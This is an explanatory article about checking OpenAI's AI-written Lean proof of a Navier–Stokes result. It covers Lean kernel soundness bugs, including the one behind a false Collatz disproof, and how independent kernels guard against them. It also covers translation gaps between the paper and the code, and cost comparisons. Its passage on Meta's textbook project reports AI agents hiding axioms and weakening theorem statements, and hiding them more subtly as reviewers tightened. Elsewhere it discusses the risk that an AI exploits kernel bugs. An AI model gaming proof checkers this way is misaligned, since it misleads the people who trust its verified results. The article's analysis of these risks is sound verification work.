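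It is unclear whether anyone outside OpenAI has completed and published a Comparator run on the repository. The front page mentions none. In the comments on Fortnow's Computational Complexity post, a reader asked how much certainty the Lean certificate gives. Another replied that bugs in Lean seem to matter only in adversarial examples and that a wrong statement is the more likely problem, but that "presumably" people had checked the statement carefully by then. A useful report of a run would name the exact copy of the code, the challenge file, and the kernels with their versions. The versions matter because of a bug that became known six weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

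### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's code had no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported a bug in the kernel.

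De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to the kernel's handling of nested types. Lean users define many types by listing the ways to build their members. A list, for instance, is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list. A nested type refers to itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type to stand in for the list of trees. Some types have a phantom parameter, an input that plays no part in how their members are built. This parameter vanishes when the kernel generates the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could hide an ill-formed expression there and use it to derive `False`.

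Lean's elaborator does check that position, so ordinary code cannot trigger the bug. An attacker needs a metaprogram that sends the definition straight to the kernel. Some users suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker can also write `.olean` files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

The usual precautions did not catch the flaw. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used it to prove 0 = 1. `#print axioms` reported no axioms, and leanchecker accepted the proof. According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Comparator gave no protection either, because the flaw survives export and replay. Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which checked the phantom parameter but had an unrelated bug. It did not check the type name in a projection, an expression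 that extracts one component of a structure, and the false proof put a projection in the place that Lean's kernel ignored. The nanoda bug had been reported and fixed a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

De Moura's team pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. The kernel now checks the phantom parameters too.

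### Does OpenAI's version contain the fix?

Yes. The public vulnerability record, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, lists versions before 4.32.2 as affected, along with the test version 4.33.0-rc1. OpenAI used 4.34.0-rc2, which came out on 21 August. By then the developers had fixed several other bugs, as the notes for Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026) show:

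| Version | Date in 2026 | Kernel bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | 22 July | One that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol and that Comparator already blocked |
| 4.32.2 | 28 July | The one behind the Collatz disproof |
| 4.33.0 | 10 August | Several more, including one that could get past Comparator unless nanoda ran as well |
| 4.34.0-rc2 | 21 August | Three more ways to prove `False` |

As a second safeguard for nested types, OpenAI's version rejects definitions in which the new type appears with the wrong parameters, even in places the kernel did not previously check.

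Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find the last three bugs. In one, the kernel stored which expressions it had found equal and combined these results, so the outcome of a check could depend on earlier checks. In another, the kernel incorrectly determined whether certain expressions were propositions, which let a proof extract data that should have been inaccessible. The third was in the software that runs the kernel. Lean counts the references to each object in memory, and on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make that counter overflow and corrupt the memory.

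According to the notes for the final version, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), only deliberately constructed input can trigger any of the three bugs. The bugs matter more for a proof from an untrusted source than for people who only check their own work.

Lean can also mislead people without a fault in the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in the function that extracts parts of a text, which made Lean 4.33.1 put checkmarks next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean 4.34.0-rc1 fixed the bug, so OpenAI's version has the fix. That version also requires a newer release of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large whole numbers, because bugs in older releases could lead to wrong results.

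### How much a second kernel helps

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, took the Collatz affair as evidence against independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he says he knows of no case where such a checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares storing proof objects for a second check to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too. Isabelle doesn't need to store proof objects, because its programming language allows only a small protected part of the program to create theorems.

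De Moura argued two days later that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed a different bug in each of two kernels. Evidence from August mostly supports him. Nanoda caught every bug in the first batch Selsam found, and later rejected two attacks based on the kernel's cached comparisons. But it accepted the false proof based on misjudged propositions. The developers believe that a third kernel, Carneiro's lean4lean, does not have that bug, although it did share the one behind the Collatz disproof. These tests show that the kernels often fail in different places. But they deliberately targeted known flaws, so they aren't the case Paulson asked for, in which a second kernel exposes a false proof that people had believed.

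For the Navier–Stokes proof, the remaining worry is that GPT-6 Astra found a kernel bug and used it. One of Fortnow's readers thinks "an unchecked AI swarm" might do this. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, considers the danger theoretical so far. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. A quick first test is to search the repository for metaprograms that send definitions directly to the kernel, because a formalization of fluid mechanics has little need for them.

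### The Xena Project's four questions

Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (12 November 2026) explains how to read claims that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. According to the post, such a check is valuable, but if an AI wrote the code, it is valuable only after some tests. The post lists four questions to ask about any Lean repository. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, on a website written by AI models, repeats these questions and applies them to 26 of the site's own Lean files.

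The post's main example is OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. According to the post, nobody had yet systematically run the tests on those papers, but there is no reason to expect failures. These remarks don't cover the Navier–Stokes code, which OpenAI had published a month earlier in a separate repository.

The first question is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. For about 38 of the October results, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI does claim that the Navier–Stokes code matches statements C and D, so the question there is whether the definitions are right.

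Most of these definitions come from Mathlib, which experts have checked, and the earlier sketch of C needed only a few dozen lines on top of it. By comparison, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalized in October, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post argues that the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that the proof works. That argument is weaker for Navier–Stokes, because a faulty definition of a solution can make a non-existence theorem easier to prove. But if such a fault had made the theorem trivial, GPT-6 Astra would not have needed to formalize the pulses and the auxiliary torus.

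The second question is whether the code compiles. Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The author also ran the code in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in principle delete files during a build. The same precaution makes sense for anyone building OpenAI's repository.

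Whether a file compiles can also depend on the version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's files no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0, and only one of its 25 sets of instructions specified a version. OpenAI's front page specifies one.

The third question is whether the code proves the theorem as stated. For OpenAI's repository, a reader can check this by running Comparator with only the three standard axioms permitted. Artificial Wasteland warns that the axiom list printed by a newer command, `lake check`, covers everything in the project, including Lean's own basic library, so it doesn't show which axioms a particular theorem uses. In the site's test on a project whose only theorem uses no axioms, the command still listed all three.

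Finally, the code might exploit a bug in the official kernel. In October, Lean 4.35.0 introduced a command, `lake check`, that can help detect this (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). With the option `--paranoid`, it rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. OpenAI's version of Lean predates this command, so an outsider would have to update the project, which may require repairs, or export the proof and run the other kernels separately.

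Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, provided set theory is consistent. A programming mistake like the one behind the Collatz disproof therefore can't make con-leche accept a proof of `False`. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, which is fast enough for routine use.

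Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof. Lean's compiler turned con-leche into a working program, so a compiler bug could still cause errors. Con-ron reduces that risk. It is a translation of con-leche into Rust, with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would have to get past both programs, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that Lean's compiler and Rust's have the same bug.

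## Does the Lean proof follow the written proof?

The Lean proof does not follow the written proof at every step. It proves the same two theorems as OpenAI's paper, but relies on a different estimate in at least two places. Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen describe both places in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (6 October 2026). They conclude that the code does not correspond to the written proof, so a successful check of the code doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

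They do not dispute the theorems. If Lean accepts a proof of statement C, then C is proved whichever route the code took. But most people who study the result will read the 166-page paper rather than the code, because they want to understand the method or use one of its lemmas elsewhere. These readers need to know how much of the paper Lean has checked.

### Proving a theorem and translating a text

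People use the word "autoformalization" for two jobs. One is to prove a fixed theorem. Somebody states the theorem in Lean and makes sure that the statement is right, and an AI system then looks for any valid proof. The other is to translate a whole text, such as a paper or a textbook, so that every definition, lemma and argument keeps its meaning. A reader has to compare all of a translated text with the English to trust it, but only the statement and its definitions when the theorem is fixed.

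Bastounis and colleagues worry that people will treat a proof of a fixed theorem as if it were a translation. In one of their examples, about a cubic polynomial, an AI system turned a false English proof into a correct Lean proof.

A smaller example, not theirs, shows how this can happen. Suppose that x is a real number with x³ + x = 2. The theorem is that x = 1, and someone offers this proof: "The left side is x(x² + 1), and 2 = 1 · 2, so x = 1 and x² + 1 = 2." The theorem is true but the argument is worthless, because infinitely many pairs of real numbers multiply to 2. For the equation x(x² + 2x − 1) = 2, the same reasoning would again give only x = 1, although −1 and −2 are solutions too. An AI system asked to formalize the theorem might produce this:

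```lean
import Mathlib

theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 3 + x = 2) : x = 1 := by
  have factored : (x - 1) * (x ^ 2 + x + 2) = 0 := by
    linear_combination h
  have positive : 0 < x ^ 2 + x + 2 := by
    nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x + 1 / 2)]
  have root := (mul_eq_zero.mp factored).resolve_right positive.ne'
  linarith
```

The Lean proof uses a different factorization from the written proof. Its second factor is always positive, so the first must be zero. This argument is valid, but it doesn't show that the written one is correct.

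The usual loop of drafting, checking and revising makes such replacements likely, because no step measures how closely the draft follows the English proof. Bastounis and colleagues point out that if the English proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

They also consider fixing this by having an AI system translate the finished Lean proof back into English. Somebody would still have to check that the English matches the code, but the author would be starting from a correct proof, and a reader who doubted a step could look up the corresponding code.

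### One derivative more

In the part of the proof about the auxiliary torus, OpenAI solves v_t · ∇φ = F to find φ, a small, rapid variation in the velocity. Estimate (8.19) bounds φ's derivatives in terms of F's. To control the derivatives of φ of order m, the paper uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the Lean theorem needs them up to order m + 5.

Both numbers come from the same calculation. Write F as a sum of waves F_k e^(2πi k·Y), where k is a pair of whole numbers and F_k is the height of the wave. Each derivative multiplies a wave by at most 2π|k|. Solving the equation enlarges the wave by at most a constant times |k|, thanks to the choice of √2. So each wave adds at most

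C |k|^(m+1) |F_k|

to a derivative of φ of order m.

The heights F_k shrink quickly because F is smooth. Integrating by parts N times shows that |F_k| is at most a constant times M_N/|k|^N, where M_N is the largest size of any derivative of F up to order N. The total is therefore at most a constant times

M_N Σ |k|^(m+1−N).

It remains to choose N large enough for this sum to be finite. There are 4n pairs of whole numbers with |k₁| + |k₂| = n, so the sum over pairs behaves like a sum over n with one extra factor of n:

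| Derivatives of F used | The sum behaves like | Finite? |
|---|---|---|
| m + 3 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | no |
| m + 4 (written proof) | 1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … | yes |
| m + 5 (Lean proof) | 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + … | yes |

The paper uses the smallest N for which this method works, and the code uses the next one. The explicit constant in the code contains the sum of 1/(1 + |k₁| + |k₂|)⁴, which is about 1.48. With the third power, the sum would be about 2.77, so the same method would have given the paper's version. OpenAI hasn't explained the choice. The paper's m + 4 could also be lowered to m + 3 by a slightly cleverer argument with sums of squares.

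The Lean estimate is weaker than the paper's because it assumes more about F. This would matter if F had a limited number of derivatives. If F had ten, solving the equation and then solving it again with the first solution on the right-hand side would leave two derivatives by the paper's estimate and none by Lean's. Losing derivatives this way might look dangerous, because OpenAI's construction repeats its corrections infinitely many times.

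The Lean proof loses five derivatives per cycle instead of the written proof's four, but F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order. If each cycle has bounds on derivatives of all orders, the extra loss only means using a bound of a higher order. It could be a problem if the bounds got worse in some other way from one cycle to the next. The best evidence that the loss is harmless is that the Lean proof reaches the theorem with the weaker estimate.

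### A different inequality for the pressure

The change to estimate (10.19) is larger. This estimate is part of the uniqueness argument, which compares OpenAI's flow u with a supposed smooth rival v inside a ball of radius R. As before, w is the difference between the velocities, π is the difference between the pressures, and χ_R = φ_R⁸ is the cutoff that falls to zero outside the ball. The pressure's effect at the edge is the integral of π w · ∇χ_R, and the two proofs limit it in terms of

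A_R = (∫ χ_R |∇w|²)^(1/2) and B_R = (∫ |φ_R⁴ w|⁶)^(1/6).

A_R measures how steeply w varies inside the ball, and B_R measures how large w is. With C for a constant that may depend on the length of time considered, the written proof has

|∫ π w · ∇χ_R| ≤ (C/R) [(B_R + 1) B_R^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B_R^(3/4)],

while the Lean proof has

|∫ π w · ∇χ_R| ≤ C [(B_R^(1/2) + 1)(A_R/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B_R^(3/4)].

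The last terms agree, but only the Lean version contains A_R. Neither inequality is always stronger. If w consists of very fine, shallow ripples, A_R is far larger than B_R and the paper's bound is smaller. If A_R and B_R are both about 1/R, the paper's bound is about R^(−3/2) and the Lean bound is about R^(−2), which is smaller for large R.

Both routes begin with the same formula, which obtains the pressure difference from the products g_ij = v_i v_j − u_i u_j by applying two Riesz transforms. Both then use Hölder's inequality, which limits the integral of a product by the sizes of its factors:

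|∫ f g| ≤ ‖f‖_p ‖g‖_q, where ‖f‖_p = (∫ |f|^p)^(1/p) and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

They choose different exponents, and this leads to most of the other differences:

| | Written proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Factor that the Riesz transforms act on | the products g_ij | w times the slope of the cutoff |
| Exponent for the products | 3/2 | 6/5 |
| Exponent for the other factor | 3 | 6 |
| Bound needed for Riesz transforms | exponent 3/2, cited from the literature | exponent 2, proved in the code |
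| Times covered | almost every t | every t between 0 and T |

In the written proof, the L^(3/2) norm of the products is at most C(B_R + 1). The other factor contains the slope of the cutoff, which is at most C/R, and the L^3 norm of w. Interpolating between the L^2 norm of w, which measures its energy, and the L^6 norm, which appears in B_R, gives a factor of B_R^(1/2). Multiplying these bounds gives the paper's main term.

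The Lean proof avoids the cited theorem. It measures the other factor in the exponent 6 and applies the Sobolev inequality, which allows a change from exponent 6 to exponent 2 at the price of one derivative. In the exponent 2, the easy bound for Riesz transforms is enough. The extra derivative can fall on w, which gives A_R/R, or on the cutoff, which gives 1/R². The products then need the exponent 6/5, so w itself needs the exponent 12/5, and the code proves

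‖φ_R w‖_(12/5) ≤ ‖w‖₂^(3/4) B_R^(1/4).

Squaring this gives the B_R^(1/2) in the Lean estimate. The code also proves that the integral is continuous in time, so its bound holds at every moment, which is a small improvement on the paper.

The two estimates do the same work in the uniqueness argument. The Sobolev inequality gives B_R ≤ C(A_R + 1/R), and if one substitutes this into either estimate, the right-hand side is at most

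(C/R)(1 + A_R^(3/2))

for every R ≥ 1. Inside the ball, viscosity reduces the energy of w at a rate of A_R². Since A_R^(3/2) grows more slowly than A_R², viscosity can absorb that term, and what remains is at most a constant divided by R. It vanishes as the ball grows, whichever estimate one started from.

The uniqueness argument ends by proving that w is zero, as Bastounis and colleagues mention in a footnote. Both sides of the paper's inequality (10.19) are then zero, so the inequality is true for any pair of flows to which the Lean uniqueness result applies. Using this to prove (10.19) would be circular, but it means that an error in this part of the paper could only be in the derivation of the inequality, which Lean did not check, and not in the inequality itself.

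Bastounis and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra, the model that wrote the Lean proof, to look for mistranslations, and told it which estimate worried them. After about three minutes, it answered that the code changes "both the bound and its derivation". Because the prompt pointed to the estimate, this isn't an independent discovery, but the formulas in the answer match the code. They also compared the two estimates by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They suspect there are more differences and link to an experiment that uses AI to look for them.

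### Mistranslation or ordinary reworking?

Whether these changes are mistranslations depends on what the code was meant to formalize. The front page of OpenAI's repository describes it as formalizations of "the results presented in" the two papers, which covers the main theorems but doesn't clearly cover the intermediate steps. In its less precise announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was sharing "both a writeup of the proof and a formalization in Lean", which a reader could easily take to mean two versions of the same argument.

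In *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, Reed (2026) reports that Hansen reads the front page in this stronger sense. But Hansen told Reed, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong", and added that he wasn't calling it correct either. He thinks it entirely possible that both proofs solve the problem. Circelli's complaint is broader: "This formalisation process is trying to replace peer review."

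Mathematicians often rework each other's arguments. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, present their two-part rewriting as a readable account of OpenAI's proof, not as a new one. Someone who formalizes a proof has even more reason to change it, because a step that takes one citation on paper may take thousands of lines in Lean. Avoiding the theorem about the exponent 3/2 was sensible, and a human expert might well have done the same. Calling this a "mistranslation" is misleading if the job was to prove statements C and D.

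The word fits better if someone cites the Lean check as evidence for the paper. Quanta Magazine wrote that the check gives mathematicians confidence that the result is correct. That is a fair inference about the theorem, but not about every lemma as printed in the paper. If GPT-6 Astra had found a real mistake in the paper and repaired it without saying so, the repository would contain a lemma that differs from the printed one, as it does now. OpenAI has published no record of why the model made its changes, so an outsider cannot tell a repair from a simplification without working through the mathematics.

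Bastounis and colleagues point to no error in the derivation of either estimate. The calculation with waves proves the bound with m + 4 for the basic equation on the torus, and the paper's derivation of (10.19) relies on a standard theorem about Riesz transforms. The code also supports the paper indirectly, because formalization would probably have exposed a fundamental flaw in the construction. But Bastounis and colleagues examined only these two estimates closely, and similar names in the code and the paper don't prove that the other steps agree.

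Someone could close the gap by also stating the paper's numbered lemmas in Lean exactly as printed and proving them. This should be easy for (8.19), because the existing theorem is close to it. For (10.19), it would probably require a formal proof of the bound for the exponent 3/2, which GPT-6 Astra avoided.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the criticism in public. Reed's article of 8 October includes no comment from the company and leaves open whether it will revise or defend the code. Lean users do not seem to have replied in detail either. The Xena Project's four questions, published in November, suggest how some of these users see the matter. All four concern whether the code states and proves the paper's theorem, not whether it follows the paper's argument.

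### A number that may not exist

Bastounis and colleagues also make a general claim, that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Their argument uses an imaginary textbook. Its author writes down a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, x_k) with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

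The algebra is trivial, but r may not exist. Take k = 2 and p = x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n, the equation has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. So no n has the required property, and the textbook's remark is about a number that isn't there. A careless translation into Lean goes through anyway:

```lean
import Mathlib

def Unsolvable (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n

noncomputable def N : ℕ := sInf {n | Unsolvable n}

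noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (N + 1)

theorem obvious : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by
  ring
```

`sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or the junk value 0 if the set is empty. In Lean, N is therefore 0 and r is 1, and the theorem becomes 4 = 4. Bastounis and colleagues think a faithful translator should have refused to translate the remark.

To know when to refuse, the translator must find out whether N exists, and no computer program can do this for every polynomial. This follows from work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method to decide whether such equations have solutions. Mathematicians proved that for any program, one can write down a polynomial equation in nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. So asking whether some n leaves the equation without a solution is the same as asking whether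 the program runs forever on some input.

That question is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether a program halts on a given input. With a magic box that solved the halting problem, one could check input 0, then input 1, and so on. If the program runs forever on some input, this search would eventually find that input, but if the program halts on every input, the search would never end, so it could never establish that N doesn't exist.

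Bastounis and colleagues measure this difficulty by the number of limits needed to get an answer. The halting problem needs one: we run the program for s steps, report whether it has halted yet, and let s grow. The existence of N needs two, one for the range of n and one for the range of possible solutions. They add more alternations of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of N to get problems that need three, four or any larger number of limits. A translator that always answered correctly would have to solve all of them. No fixed number of limits is therefore enough for faithful autoformalization, which is what they mean by calling it "harder than any computational problem".

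The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. It does not rule out a translator that may also answer "the text does not prove that N exists", or one that adds the existence of N as an explicit assumption. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy system would often have to answer "I don't know", and they say they will describe how to design one in later articles.

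The same theorem would also apply to human translators, unless people can do what no program can. Mathematicians manage because authors are expected to prove that what they define exists. A translator who has such a proof only needs to follow it, without deciding anything about all polynomials. Similarly, AI systems prove difficult theorems even though no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof.

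The impossibility result has little bearing on OpenAI's paper, because it concerns an infinite family of texts, and a single paper can be easy to translate however hard the hardest text in the family is. The result also doesn't explain the two discrepancies, since m + 4 is unambiguous and GPT-6 Astra could have copied it without solving an undecidable problem. The practical warning in the example is about junk values, and it matters most for the definitions in statements C and D.

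### Meta's 26 textbooks

The textbook project that Bastounis and colleagues use as evidence from practice is a better test of translation, because its goal was to formalize the text itself. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) describes how thousands of AI agents at Meta worked through 26 open-access textbooks, from real analysis to algebraic geometry. The agents ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and spent about a week on each book. They produced more than 45,000 definitions and theorems in about 500,000 lines of Lean.

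By Meta's count, the agents successfully formalized 2,855 of the books' 4,007 statements (71.3%). The share ranged from 40% for a book on Lie groups to 98.9% for one on real analysis. A formalization had to compile to count as a success, and three AI judges graded whether it kept the meaning of the original statement and whether its proof was genuine. The judges could trace every definition that a theorem depended on. Rammal and colleagues report that human experts inspected one of the books and that the experts' findings agreed with the judges'.

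Members of the Lean community looked at other books and reached very different conclusions. Jack McCarthy examined one with a reported success rate of 56%, which matches *Geometry of Manifolds* (40 of 72 statements) in Meta's results. He found a fatal error in every statement he could locate and wrote, "The reality is that 0% of the statements here are accurately formalized." Brian Nugent looked at algebraic geometry, where Meta reported about 60%. He thought the agents had succeeded on the results Mathlib already contained and failed on all the others. Christian Merten doubted that the project had produced anything useful in this area.

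These comments come from a forum discussion, not a systematic audit, and they concern two of the harder subjects. But Meta's own paper describes how such errors arise. When the agents could not prove a statement, some hid axioms deep in the code or weakened what the theorem claimed. Others replaced a difficult object, such as a manifold (a curved space of any dimension), with an oversimplified definition, which spoiled every theorem that used it. As the AI reviewers became stricter, the agents hid their axioms in subtler ways. Slides from Meta (2026), dated June, list working with Lean experts on faithfulness and cheating as one of the next steps.

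A wrong definition does much more damage in a textbook project than in OpenAI's proof. If an agent defines a manifold incorrectly, hundreds of theorems about manifolds lose their intended meaning, and Lean reports no error. In the Navier–Stokes code, only the definitions that appear in the two final statements have to match the English.

The models have also improved since Meta's project. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested how well AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. They built an agent that could use Lean's error messages, and 87.2% of its translations compiled, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong. The researchers also removed the agent's tools, one at a time and in combination. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the gain in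 compiling code, but nearly half of that gain consisted of translations that failed the check for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues predict this effect for a loop that stops as soon as the code compiles.

In the version of 19 October, Zhang and colleagues added GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to their test. The judge, an older model called GPT-5.2, accepted 83% of the translations by each of them, compared with 21% of its own from a single attempt. A closer review of 54 rejected translations by the two newer models found real errors in only 4, so most of these rejections were the judge's mistakes. Other AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, carried out this review, using a procedure the researchers had first tested against human verdicts. The test covers single statements, where GPT-6 Astra now seems to make few errors. It doesn't measure how closely a model follows a long argument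 when an easier proof is available.

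## How much cheaper has formal proof become?

The day after OpenAI's announcement, John D. Cook estimated on his blog how long people would have needed to write the Lean proof. He started from a rule of thumb that Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk of Radboud University in the Netherlands gave in 2005: formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about one working week of 40 hours. Research papers are denser, and they can build on anything ever published, whereas page 100 of a textbook depends mostly on the 99 pages before it. So Cook supposed that a page of research takes 20 times as much work. For OpenAI's 166 pages, this gives

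166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 person-hours,

or about 66 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours. The ratio is about 7,800, which Cook rounds to four orders of magnitude. He hesitates over the word "revolutionary", then uses it.

### Is the human estimate realistic?

Cook's factor of 20 is a guess, and it implies 20 weeks of work for a single page. The formalization of the Feit–Thompson theorem, which people completed without AI, gives some idea of whether that is reasonable. The theorem says that every finite group with an odd number of elements can be built from very simple pieces, and its original 1963 proof fills 255 pages. Fifteen people took six years to formalize it, according to the Chinese news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). If all of them had worked full time, that would be 180,000 hours, or about 700 per page, which is nearly 18 times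 the 2005 figure. Some of them probably worked part time, so the true factor was lower, and Cook's 20 looks high but not absurd.

The effort also depends heavily on what others have already formalized. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, by Barendregt and Wiedijk, describes two formalizations of the fundamental theorem of algebra, which says that every non-constant polynomial has a complex root. Three people in Nijmegen took two years. John Harrison took a few days on his own, mainly because he, unlike the Nijmegen team, already had a large library of proved results. A human team working on Navier–Stokes today would have Mathlib's calculus but would have to write most of the fluid mechanics, so it would start with more of what it needed than the Nijmegen team did, but less than Harrison did.

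That suggests 40 hours per page is now too high. But one of Cook's readers thought the 2005 figure was still roughly right, and pointed to the cryptographer Dan Bernstein's account of working with proof assistants.

### Hours and dollars

A bigger problem is that Cook divides labour by elapsed time. The 132,800 hours are the total for everyone involved, but the 17 hours are how long OpenAI had to wait. A team of 15 people could in principle share Cook's hours and finish in about 4.4 years, so a comparison of waiting times still gives a speed-up of some 2,300 times.

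Comparing labour with labour is harder, because OpenAI has not said how many agents wrote the Lean code. If 1,000 agents worked throughout, they spent 17,000 agent-hours, and Cook's ratio falls from 7,800 to about 8. With 7,800 agents, the ratio would be 1. But an agent may do much more work in an hour than a person does, so money is a better measure of the resources each method uses.

The only figure for the cost of the Lean work is still the unsourced guess of $1 million to $2 million by one of Cook's readers. The reader equated this sum with about 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time, which means $100 to $200 an hour, and concluded that people would have cost around ten times as much as the AI. The table shows how the two comparisons change with Cook's factor:

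| Research page compared with textbook page | Person-hours | Divided by 17 hours | Divided by 10,000 hours (reader's guess at the cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × | 6,640 | 390 | 0.7 |
| 5 × | 33,200 | 2,000 | 3 |
| 10 × | 66,400 | 3,900 | 7 |
| 20 × (Cook) | 132,800 | 7,800 | 13 |
| 50 × | 332,000 | 19,500 | 33 |

The cost in dollars has therefore fallen by closer to one order of magnitude than four. If research pages were no harder to formalize than textbook pages, people would have been cheaper. The comparison also depends on the hourly rate. At $50 an hour, Cook's 132,800 hours would cost $6.6 million, only three to seven times the guessed cost.

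Better evidence on cost comes from Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic published a complete Lean proof in early September and reported that its agents produced about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* multiplies that count by $50 per million tokens, the public price of a comparable model, and gets $300,000. Anthropic ran an internal model and presumably paid less. If OpenAI's formalization also cost $300,000, Cook's hours, at $150 each, would cost about 66 times as much.

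On these figures, a reasonable guess is that the Navier–Stokes formalization cost ten to a hundred times less than expert work would have, though the true factor could be well outside that range. The time required fell by a much larger factor, which matters more for some purposes, because a company that can pay for 66 years of expert work still can't easily get it done in a weekend.

### Other recent formalizations

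OpenAI's 17-hour formalization is less unusual than it seems. Over 24 days in October, Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The start-up Math, Inc. formalized two theorems about the densest way to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. By August, FormaTheoria, a system built by a group at Tsinghua University, had formalized four theorems about finite groups, including Feit–Thompson.

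| Project | Written proof | Time | Code | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | 166 pages | 17 hours | no published count | unknown |
| Anthropic, Fermat | 129 pages, plus the literature behind them | 11 days | 13 million lines | occasional short instructions |
| Axiom, finite simple groups | about 15,000 pages | 24 days | 43.1 million lines | staff planned the work and stepped in often |
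| Math, Inc., spheres in 24 dimensions | one paper | – | about 120,000 lines | supplied the paper |
| Tsinghua, four theorems | 1,037 pages | about 7 months | 994,000 lines | decided doubtful cases |

Axiom formalized about 26 pages an hour and OpenAI about 10. OpenAI's 17 hours are also consistent with how fast agents write code. At Axiom's density of about 2,900 lines per page of the original proof, OpenAI's paper would take about 480,000 lines. Agents in the Fermat project averaged about 1.2 million lines a day, or about 840,000 in 17 hours.

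Cook's method gives strange results for the other projects. For the classification it yields 12 million person-hours, about 21,000 times the 576 hours that Axiom took. For Fermat it yields only 390 times the 11 days that project took, although the Fermat code is vast. The difference arises because page counts leave out the earlier mathematics that a proof relies on. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof fills 129 pages, but it draws on a large body of modern number theory that Mathlib did not contain. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize the theorem, reckons that Anthropic's agents worked through thousands of pages. OpenAI's paper uses less advanced tools and contains more of its own argument, so its length is a better guide to the work involved.

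### How much people still did

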